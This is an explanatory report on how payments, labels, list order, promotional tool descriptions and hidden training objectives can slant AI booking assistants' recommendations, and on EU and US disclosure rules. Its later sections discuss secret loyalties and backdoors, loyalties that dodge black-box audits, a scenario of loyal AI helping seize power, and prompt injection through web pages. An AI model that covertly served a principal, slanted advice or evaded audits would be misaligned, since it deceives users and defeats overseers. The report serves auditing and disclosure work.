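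### How labels and list position change an agent's choice

A label can also change which option the model picks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop on a mock website that showed eight products at a time. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. The models were less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one the site had tagged "Overall Pick".

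Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked models to choose between a tool with a promotional description and one with a neutral description. Adding a "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of the five models. For DeepSeek-V3 the fall was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This part of the study was exploratory and covered three types of tool, chosen partly because earlier tests had shown large effects for them.

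If these results hold for hotels, a tool owner that labels its advertisements honestly will lose recommendations to one that does not. That would give tool owners a commercial reason to omit labels, though the census cannot show whether this is why labels are so rare.

Pouryousef and colleagues report that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), found the penalty was weaker when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform. An operator might write a line like that simply to introduce its assistant, without intending to favour sponsors.

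A prominent paid position can also help a product more than its sponsored label hurts it. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, in a simulated shop that labelled sponsored products and placed them near the top of the search results. The best available choice made up 100% of the model's purchases without sponsored placement and 63.3% with it. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, the model bought it in 48 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 before. Allouah and colleagues varied tags and positions separately, whereas *CAVEAT* combined them, which may explain why sponsorship hurt products in the first experiment and helped them in the second.

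The best position differs between models. All three models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight identical products about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. The effects also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an MCP server returns.

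These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A model update can therefore change the value of a paid position even if the tool owner's list stays the same.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents running on five models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people do, and were less deterred by a low rank. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly at lower reasoning settings, and more reasoning reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that showed one. A low reasoning setting may therefore give the tool owner's ranking more influence over an assistant's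 recommendations.

The order of options also tends to matter more when the model has little other reason to prefer one. A shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the seller's persuasive cues had little effect. Order may similarly matter more when every hotel on a list meets the customer's conditions.

These experiments measured what the agents chose, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that a model's choice of product does not measure how much the buyer benefits.

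### A label that does not depend on the model

Many separate tool owners insert advertisements, so a labelling standard that only advertising networks adopted would miss most of the identified cases. All the servers use MCP, so Pouryousef and colleagues propose building the label into MCP. Each paid item in a tool's results would carry standard fields: a sponsored flag, the advertiser's name, the reason for selecting the item, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination.

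The client would read these fields directly and display them beside the item whatever the model wrote, so the model could not remove them. In the Lisbon case, the customer would see the assistant's two sentences about Hotel A and, next to the booking button, a note that the hotel pays the search service a commission.

The client would still have to work out which item an answer refers to. This is simple when the answer includes the hotel's link, but harder when the model compares three hotels in a paragraph without linking to any. The operator would also have to install a client that displays the note, and an agency that received part of the commission might prefer not to.

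The proposal also relies on tool owners to declare their own advertisements. Clients and directories could check the links for undeclared affiliate codes or redirects. A redirect may mean that the tool owner is tracking clicks, but it does not prove that anyone is paying for them. Even with a truthful label, the customer would not know whether the commission had moved Hotel A up the list, or which hotels the tool owner had left out.

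Because of the label penalty, a model that reads the new fields may avoid the paid hotels, so tool owners will still have a reason not to declare them. The client could instead show the fields only to the customer. That would remove the penalty, but the model could no longer take the payment into account. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

### Generative engine optimisation

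A hotel can also try to influence recommendations without paying the tool owner, by changing web pages that a model may retrieve. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that models will cite it or recommend its subject. It developed from search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page's rank in search results.

Companies already sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) as a service. GetMint, a French start-up, says it has identified 90 rules for content that AI systems will favour, and claims 100 clients, including the fashion brand Lacoste (The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*). A consultant quoted in the same article recommends citing scientific papers, adding a page of frequently asked questions, and publishing structured, regularly updated information.

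Some of this content would help customers too. A hotel that publishes its current prices and cancellation terms in a clear format gives the model better information. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025), a study of hotel-booking agents, reports that the agents prioritise structured data such as price and availability, whereas visual and emotional appeals sway human customers.

The measured effects of GEO are much weaker than its marketing suggests. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that a recent benchmark found most GEO methods ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimisation still worked. This may be because a page has to be retrieved before its wording can matter. That is probably not the whole explanation, since the same paper finds that what AI search engines retrieve does not closely follow ordinary search rankings. Replying publicly to guest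 reviews, a popular piece of advice, made no difference in the earlier hotel experiments.

Rewriting a product description can increase sales when the model is certain to see the new text. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI system data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve one product's description on their mock website. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in 25% of the experiments and had no clear benefit in the rest. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. A gain of that size would be worthwhile if eight products each had a 12.5% share.

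The effect of a persuasive phrase also depends on which model reads it. In a test with headphones, *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that an appeal to authority influenced GPT-4o about as much as a 20% difference in price, but influenced Claude Sonnet less than a 2% difference would. A hotel that wrote its page to persuade one model might gain nothing from another.

*What Drives AI Citations?* also cites an audit in which AI search engines strongly preferred independent coverage to brands' own pages. Hotel A might therefore gain more from a favourable article in a travel magazine than from rewriting its own website. If it paid for the article and the model retrieved the text and used it in an answer, the recommendation would be sponsored. If Hotel A rewrote only its own page, it might have the same influence without sponsorship. The travel agency might struggle to tell the two cases apart, especially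 if its search service encrypts the retrieved text.

Some people go further and hide instructions in a web page or tool result, which can make the model promote a product or do something else the user never asked for.

### Sales language in tool descriptions

Promotional writing can affect a hotel recommendation before the model sees any hotels. If an assistant can choose among several hotel search tools, its choice determines which hotels it will consider. Tool owners usually write their own descriptions in public directories of MCP servers, so an owner can gain traffic by writing a more attractive one.

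Wang tested this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, a model read a request and two tool descriptions, then had to call one of the tools. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "world-class" and a claim of popularity among developers, raised a tool's share by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as a weather forecast's resolution, raised it only about as much as one superlative did.

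Being listed first gave one of two identical tools an even larger advantage, 72 points, meaning that a model chose it about 86% of the time. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position, so a directory cannot correct for order by assuming that the first place is always best.

Praise sometimes led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. For a request that needed 15 web sources, one tool could return only 5 results and the other could return 20. Nano chose the 5-result tool in 8% of trials without praise and 68% with it, and mini went from 0% to 43%. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. The models seem to have had more trouble comparing quantities than recognising an obvious mismatch, although Wang made this distinction only after seeing the data.

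Wang planned the main analysis in advance, but the results remain provisional until independent raters finish checking the phrases. Larger models may also resist praise better. In the exploratory tests, promotional descriptions swayed all five models, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was swayed least. Warning the models in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, by 12 points.

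Changing the format of the descriptions helped more. When Wang put each tool's limits in separate data fields and removed the sales language, nano chose a capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. Wang recommends that directories adopt this format and randomise the order of their lists. The travel agency can avoid the problem more simply by connecting only one hotel search it has chosen, but that tool's owner would then decide which hotels the model sees for every customer.

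## What it means for a model to have an undisclosed objective

Suppose the travel agency switches to a hotel search that accepts no commissions, and also keeps advertising and persuasive web pages out of the model's input. The assistant might still favour one hotel chain because of something in the model's weights. The agency would then want to know whether the model has an objective that the developer never disclosed.

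A model's "objective" can mean what the developer says the model should do, what its training rewarded, or what best explains its choices. These can differ even if nobody has tampered with the model.

### Three meanings of "objective"

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes between what designers want a system to do, the simplified goal they build into it, and what it does in use. One example is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applications. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the applications of people it had already hired. Without being asked to, the tool learned to give lower ratings to applications with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

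Something similar could happen to the booking assistant. Suppose the developer that retrained the model for travel says the model recommends the hotel that best fits the request. During training, the developer rewarded answers that test customers accepted without asking anything further. These customers accepted familiar names more readily, so answers that named large chains earned slightly more reward.

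| Meaning | In the booking assistant | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Recommend the hotel that best fits the request | Anyone who reads the developer's documents |
| Rewarded objective | Give answers that test customers accept at once | The developer |
| Behavioural objective | Recommend the best fit, but prefer a large chain when hotels are close | Anyone who runs the right tests, though only in part |

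The stated objective may also differ from what the developer privately wants, which no document can settle.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a behavioural objective can be trivial. A bottle cap behaves as if its objective were to act like a bottle cap, but it pursues nothing. The paper uses the term "mesa-objective" for a goal that a trained model uses to score possible outputs as it searches for a good one. Whether a model works this way depends on its internal structure, so no one can tell from its answers alone.

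The booking model may therefore have only learned to produce familiar names after requests like these, without having a goal of promoting chains. The difference would matter if circumstances changed. A model with only a habit of naming chain X would keep doing so even where it didn't help the chain, while a model that pursued the chain's interests might find ways to help that never came up in training.

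### From accidental preference to secret loyalty

Several kinds of undisclosed influence could make an assistant favour chain X or Hotel A, and an operator would need to respond to each differently.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental preference | A tendency that training produced without anyone intending it | The model favours chain X because raters recognised its name |
| Concealed instruction | Text in the model's input that the affected person cannot see | A host adds "prefer chain X" above the agency's system prompt |
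| Backdoor | A trained link between a fixed trigger and a fixed response | The model names Hotel A whenever a request contains a certain phrase |
| Hidden objective | A goal the model pursues without the operator's knowledge | The model steers customers towards longer stays |
| Secret loyalty | A hidden objective, intentionally given, of advancing one party's interests | The model looks for ways to bring customers to chain X |

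The agency could avoid a host's concealed instruction by moving the same model to another host, but an accidental preference, a backdoor or a secret loyalty would remain because it is in the model's weights.

A secret loyalty is one type of hidden objective. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes how a model acquired a hidden goal from what the goal is. An extremist might deliberately give a model an ideology, which would be intentional but not a loyalty to anyone. A model might also become loyal to its developer's chief executive by accident, because a badly designed reward favoured answers that served the executive.

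In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon explains that the maker of a backdoor decides in advance what triggers it and what the model then does. With a secret loyalty, the maker chooses only a goal, and the model works out which actions serve it. The model therefore needs some internal representation of the party it serves and what would help that party.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) instead treats a secret loyalty as a kind of backdoor that becomes more like a full loyalty as it activates in a wider range of circumstances. An operator whose supplier says it has "tested for backdoors" should therefore ask whether the tests covered only fixed triggers.

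### How widely a loyalty is active and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues give the most detailed definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. In their abstract, they define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a government, a company executive or another powerful actor.

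Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a research organisation's summary of the paper, requires that somebody "intentionally caused" the model to advance the principal's interests. The paper's abstract does not require intention, so if Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions were an accident, they could count only under the abstract's wording. The summary's stricter wording is more useful to an operator because a deliberate act calls for an investigation as well as the correction an accident would need.

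Kwon and colleagues place loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger to a model that continually judges for itself whether to act. Action breadth runs from one fixed action to whatever the model judges useful. Applied to the booking assistant, the extremes look like this:

| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only after a trigger** | Names Hotel A when a request contains a set phrase | After a set phrase, helps chain X in whatever way suits the conversation |
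| **Active all the time** | Mentions chain X's app in every answer | Considers whether each request offers a chance to help chain X, and often does nothing |

The agency would soon notice an assistant that mentioned the same app in every answer. The hardest model to detect would be one that was always alert and free to choose its methods. It might write a search query that favors chain X or leave out a rival's best feature, yet still recommend the rival when the rival is plainly better.

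A model can be secretly loyal to someone without openly promoting them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model might work harder for its principal than for other people, or trust the principal's statements too much. A booking model could check other hotels' room descriptions against guest reviews but accept chain X's without checking, and each answer would still look careful.

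### Hard cases

Suppose the owner of a model's developer has praised chain X in interviews for years. The training text includes those interviews, and the model comes to favour the chain. The owner benefits if he holds shares in it, but the preference is accidental because nobody planned it. The case is harder to classify if the developer discovers the preference and deliberately keeps it to please him, even though it did not intend to create it. For an operator, the decision to keep it deserves the same treatment as a secret loyalty, although the definition does not clearly cover it.

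*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that accidental loyalties may be less dangerous because the beneficiary has made no plans to use them. It also warns that if such accidents are common, someone who created a loyalty on purpose could more easily pass it off as accidental.

Suppose the agency writes "prefer chain X, our partner" in its system prompt and does not tell its customers. The agency knows about the preference, so it is not a hidden objective to the agency, but the customers face a concealed instruction, as in the sponsored-flight experiments. Kwon and colleagues' phrase "operators, auditors, or users" leaves some doubt about whether telling only one of these groups counts as disclosure, so it is clearer to say who does not know.

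**A loyalty known to the developer but not the operator.** Suppose a developer deliberately trains its model to favour a hotel company it owns. The developer's engineers and managers all know this, but the agency does not. This is a secret loyalty, with the developer as the principal. If the developer described the preference in a public document, the loyalty would be overt even if the agency never read the document. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that depends on somebody reading the document and on how it is worded. A statement that the model "may favour selected partners" reveals that a preference exists but not whom it benefits.

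Suppose a developer's chief executive likes quiet hotels, and the company trains its model to value quiet. If she later prefers lively hotels, this model will keep recommending quiet ones. A model loyal to her would switch to lively ones once it learned of the change. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* counts only the second kind of model as secretly loyal, because its goal is to serve her interests, whatever they turn out to be.

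### When several objectives fit the same behaviour

These definitions depend on what a model is trying to do, but an operator can observe only its behavior. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as an identification problem, because different reward functions can produce the same outputs, so the outputs may not reveal which objective the model has. Two objectives may also lead to the same behavior throughout training and to different behavior in new conditions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to find doors or to find red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

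In the hotel case, let *u*(*h*) be how well hotel *h* fits the customer's request, on a scale from 0 to 10. An honest assistant picks the hotel with the highest

*u*(*h*).

A slanted one picks the hotel with the highest

*u*(*h*) + 0.3 × *x*(*h*),

where *x*(*h*) is 1 if the hotel belongs to chain X and 0 if it does not. If an independent hotel scores 8.0 and a chain X hotel scores 7.8, the honest assistant picks the independent hotel. The slanted one picks chain X, whose score rises to 8.1.

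Suppose the agency tests its assistant on 500 requests, and in each one the best hotel leads by at least a full point. An extra 0.3 points cannot change the result, so both objectives would produce the same 500 answers. If the agency put the chance of a slant at 1% before the tests, it should still put it at 1% after a perfect score, however many tests of this kind it runs.

If a chain X hotel is a close runner-up in 10% of requests, the slant will shift 5,000 of an assistant's 50,000 yearly recommendations to the chain. Each customer loses at most 0.3 points, so complaints are unlikely to expose it.

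The agency can learn more from close cases, but it is least sure of the right answer in them. Its estimate of a hotel's fit could easily be wrong by half a point, so a single choice of chain X is weak evidence of a slant. The agency could instead show the model two hotels that differ only in the chain's name, in random order. An honest assistant that attaches no importance to the name would pick chain X about half the time, while the slanted one would always pick it. If the model chose chain X in all ten trials, that result would be 1,024 times as likely under the slanted objective as under the honest one. The agency's 1% suspicion should then rise to about 91%, if these are the only two possibilities.

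The model may also favour the chain because it treats the name as evidence of reliable service, which could be reasonable. If the model instead split its choices evenly, the agency could rule out a general slant towards the chain, but not one that affects only business travellers. Each test rules out some objectives but leaves others that fit all the results so far.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the remaining uncertainty. They compared answers from a model before and after training that made it less toxic, and asked which objectives could explain the change. They assumed that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and that the probability of preferring the new answer to the old one is

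σ(α*θ* · (*φ*ₙ − *φ*ₒ)).

Here *φ*ₙ and *φ*ₒ list the features of the new and old answers as numbers, *θ* holds the weight of each feature, and α sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the preference. As before, σ converts the total into a probability.

The researchers started with a wide range of possible weights and narrowed it over several rounds of evidence. They then trained the original model using the average of the remaining weights as a reward. This reduced toxic answers about as much as training with the real reward. For hotel recommendations, the method could include a weight for whether a hotel belongs to chain X. Clear-cut tests would leave that weight uncertain, so an auditor could see where evidence was missing.

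Unlike the travel agency, Bou and colleagues had chosen the real reward themselves, so they could check their result, and they had the model from before the training. The method also covers only objectives that can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the true objective is not one of these, the range of weights can still narrow steadily around a wrong answer.

### How serious the threat is

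In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson considers a future in which AI systems do nearly all AI research. A model secretly loyal to one person could then pass that loyalty to its successors, until all of a company's most powerful systems served that person and helped them seize power. Davidson calls the document a rough research note and accepts that such an attack could be truly catastrophic only with AI far more capable than today's.

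Davidson still wants researchers to start now, because detection methods take time to develop. Companies might also need to record all their training data, which would require building systems well in advance. In January 2026 he guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May, makes that guess look optimistic, because detection rates for its deliberately built examples stayed low even when auditors knew the principal.

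In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne rank deliberate changes to models by sophistication. Systematic political bias is the easiest to detect, because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject. Backdoors are harder to find and already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne consider a loyalty that a model pursues through its own planning the most severe long-term threat, but they judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, situational awareness and autonomy it would require. That judgement may already be less true of newer models.

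The public evidence for deliberate loyalties comes from research. In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues cite experimental models and the Grok case, neither of which is a proven, deliberate loyalty in a commercial product. A reported backdoor in DeepSeek R1 is a partial exception. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into the model's training data that let users bypass its safeguards, but their source is an account that he co-wrote. Even if that account is accurate, the backdoor made the model obey whoever used it rather than serve a particular party.

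Defenders have some advantages against a deliberate attacker that they lack against an accident of training. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that an attacker has to interfere with a development process that the defenders control, and may leave traces in its logs and data. The threat of losing his career or freedom may also deter him. But he can study the auditors' methods and refine his work until the model passes their audits. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so the traces may not lead to consequences.

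An attacker must also give the model exactly the goal he wants, which may be difficult. However, a failed attempt could leave the model with some other unwanted goal, so the attacker's failure would not necessarily protect anyone else.

Kwon sees another advantage in the limited number of plausible principals. Auditors can ask whether a model favours a particular government or company, which is easier than asking whether it has any hidden goal. He acknowledges that each check takes a lot of work, because auditors must test many situations and separate a real loyalty from ordinary variation. For the travel agency, the plausible principals would include hotel chains, booking sites, airlines and the developer's own investors, though few of them could influence the training.

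The agency could also compare models from several developers. One attacker is unlikely to have reached them all, so a loyalty in one model might stand out. But models differ for many other reasons, as the New York hotel experiment showed, so a small slant towards chain X could easily go unnoticed.

Banerjee and Aarne do not consider financially motivated groups a leading threat, because this kind of attack is difficult and pays poorly compared with stealing a model or demanding a ransom. This reasoning applies better to outside criminals than to a developer. A developer that wanted to favour its own hotel company would not need to break into anything, and a slight slant in the model's recommendations could bring it thousands of bookings from a single agency.

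## What published documents and disclosure rules reveal

Developers publish descriptions of their models, suppliers sign contracts with operators, and laws in the European Union and the United States now require some disclosure about training data and advertising. Most of these documents exist because of concerns about safety, copyright or liability, so an operator has to search them for clues about recommendations. A developer that slanted its model towards its own hotels, for example, would be unlikely to disclose it.

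### The documents an operator can obtain

The travel agency could collect five kinds of document about its booking assistant.

| Document | Contents | Who writes it | Who checks it | Influence it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Intended uses, test results, known risks | Developer | Often nobody outside, though some developers hire evaluators | Investors, payments, raters' tastes |
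| Behaviour specification | How the developer wants the model to act | Developer | Mostly the developer | Preferences that training produced by accident |
| Training-data summary | Kinds of data and the largest sources | Developer | In the EU, a regulator can check that it is complete | How much each source mattered; text the model reads later |
| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets and software in a product | Each supplier | The buyer, for files it holds | Payments, ranking rules, training goals |
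| Contract | Duties, prices and liability | Usually the larger company | The parties, and a court if they disagree | Anyone who has not signed |

A model card describes one model, while a system card also covers the product around it, such as its filters and tools. In these documents, developers more readily report what their models can do than basic facts about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 large developers published tests of their models' abilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Six, including OpenAI and Google, disclosed neither a full set of basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, nor the other models used to build it.

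Some developers publish a model's documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised questions. Smaller developers often publish nothing. An earlier study of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card.

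A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* or *Claude's Constitution*, sets out the developer's aims for a model. The *Model Spec* rules out pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. If the agency found its assistant pushing OpenAI's products, it could cite that sentence in a complaint. But a specification contains only the developer's stated aims, and the model's behaviour may not match them.

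An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find out whether a product contains a faulty library. The booking assistant's list might name the base model, the retrained version, the datasets used for retraining and the code that connects to the hotel search, each with a version number and supplier. It can also include a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An operator that downloads a model can compute the hash itself and compare it with the one on the list. The agency rents its model, so it has no file to check and must trust the host that the model named on the list is the one in use.

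The contract is the only one of these documents that the agency can help write. It could require the tool owner to mark every hotel that pays a commission, and the host to give notice before it changes the model or adds instructions. These clauses would make concealment riskier, but they would not reveal it. They also bind only the companies that sign. The tool owner can promise to report payments from Hotel A but may not know that Hotel A also paid a magazine whose article the assistant retrieves. A small agency may also have to accept a supplier's standard terms.

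### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' Index is the broadest measure of what developers disclose. It gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it afterwards. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent the companies their scores. The average rose by almost 10 points, mostly because of the companies' corrections and new disclosures.

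The Index's average score was 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because the team kept only 9 of the indicators unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones, some of them deliberately stricter. The team also scored different companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 6 points on average, so the change in companies accounts for most of the 17-point drop.

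Individual companies' scores changed far more than that. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Some companies withdrew information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed no supplier. That information would have been useful to an operator interested in investors' influence, because Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI.

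*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026, but no 2026 edition of the Index appears to have followed. The scores therefore describe flagship models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced.

The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' impact and 31% for how they acquired their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although news reports had already described several other companies' licences. The companies earned 67% for behaviour specifications and related policies.

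The four firms that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) disclosed much more than the rest, averaging 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks.

Part of the gap may come from how the team gathered information. All four business suppliers wrote their own reports for the Index, which gave them a chance to reveal new facts, while the team compiled reports for most of the others. But among the seven companies that wrote their own, the four business suppliers still averaged 68, while the other three averaged 36. With so few companies, this only hints that business customers get more information. Amazon scored 39, slightly below Google, so an agency cannot assume that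 a business supplier will be open.

The agency would learn little about who benefits from its recommendations, even from a score of 100. The indicators don't cover a developer's investors, its advertising, or payments for recommending a product. A company can also earn a point without revealing the relevant information if it explains that it lacks the information and names the party that has it, or if it makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure.

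Scores also depend on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average was 64.1%, well above the Index's 41. The Swiss model Apertus 70B scored highest, at 90.5%.

### What the AI Act requires developers to disclose

The AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task. The language model behind the booking assistant is an example. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must give certain information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The travel agency should receive this information if it built the assistant itself, but if it bought a finished assistant from a software firm, the developer must inform that firm.

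The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information that the EU AI Act requires a model's developer to give companies that build the model into their own systems. This includes the model's intended tasks, size, architecture, licence and usage rules, and the type and origin of its training data. The list has no item for owners, investors, advertisers or payments. The developer may also protect trade secrets, and need not provide any of this information if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

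Regulators can obtain more. Annex XI of the Act requires a technical file that explains, among other things, what the developer designed the model to optimise for. That explanation would be useful to an operator worried about hidden objectives. But the developer has to hand over the file only if a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks for it, and both must keep it confidential.

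Article 53 also requires every developer of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different levels of detail for different sources.

| Source of training data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names of the large ones, meaning those above 3% of all public data of that type |
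| Websites it scraped | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |
| Data labelled or rated by people | A description in the developer's own words |

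The entry for other models' output could help the agency. It covers training in which one model judges another's answers, so a summary should reveal a judge such as GPT-4o, the suspected cause of the shift towards Brooks and Hyatt in the brand experiments. The entry for licensed data helps much less, because the agency would learn that a developer had licensed some text but not whether it came from a newspaper group or a travel magazine. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about their own licences. That makes sense for copyright, but an operator is not a party to those licences.

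The template does not require developers to describe text that the model reads while in use, such as search results, unless the model also learns from it. In a footnote, the Commission accepts that this text may significantly influence the model's answers and allows developers to describe it voluntarily.

A company that modifies someone else's model may also have to publish a summary of its own training data that names the original model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally applies when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 used about three times the computing power that went into the Kimi base. If Cursor offered the model in the EU, its summary would probably have had to name Kimi K2.5. The firm that retrained the agency's model on travel conversations almost certainly used far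 less than a third, so it would not have to publish a summary.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five on up to 242 points of detail. Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 92.9%, and Phi-4 lowest, at 33.3%. Where the template calls for information about public data, Microsoft assured readers that it follows the law on personal information.

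These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, which may differ from how much a reader learns. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned an A for usefulness. It said it had trained only on licensed data, but the template did not require it to name any licensors.

The search took place before anyone could enforce the duty. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office, but it has to describe the facts and explain which rule the developer broke. The agency would therefore struggle to complain about a preference for chain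 X that it could not yet demonstrate, though it could complain about a missing summary.

### Rules on advertising and ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with commercial influence more directly. Article 26 requires online platforms to tell users which items are advertisements, on whose behalf they appear and who paid for them. Article 27 requires platforms to list in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use to select and order information.

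These duties apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. A chatbot writes a new answer for one person, so it does not clearly fit. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but the Act's advertising and recommender rules cover search engines only if the Commission designates them as "very large". That requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate the feature. Designation would require OpenAI to keep a public archive of the feature's advertisements.

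The travel agency sells trips and does not publish other people's content, so it is probably not a platform. The tool owner might be one if it runs a hotel marketplace. Then the agency could learn from the marketplace's terms that commission is among the ranking criteria, but not how much Hotel A pays or how many places it gained in the ranking. It is also unclear whether the duty to label advertisements extends to data that the marketplace sends to another company's software.

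EU consumer law comes closer to the Lisbon case. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans a business from showing consumers search results without disclosing payments made for a higher rank. An increased commission counts as such a payment if it buys a better position. It is uncertain whether a two-sentence answer from an assistant is a "search result". If it is, the agency might break the rule because of a commission only the tool owner knew about.

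The United States relies on a general ban on deception, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decision. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, people who recommend a product should disclose a financial connection that customers would not expect and that would change how much they trust the recommendation. An assistant that called Hotel A the best match without mentioning a payment could be deceptive, and the FTC would not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead.

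All these rules aim to inform the customer. She may see a label, though labels had only a limited effect in the book experiment. The agency may still never learn the terms of the deal. The American ban also works mainly after the fact, once a complaint or investigation has revealed the payment.

### California's training-data law

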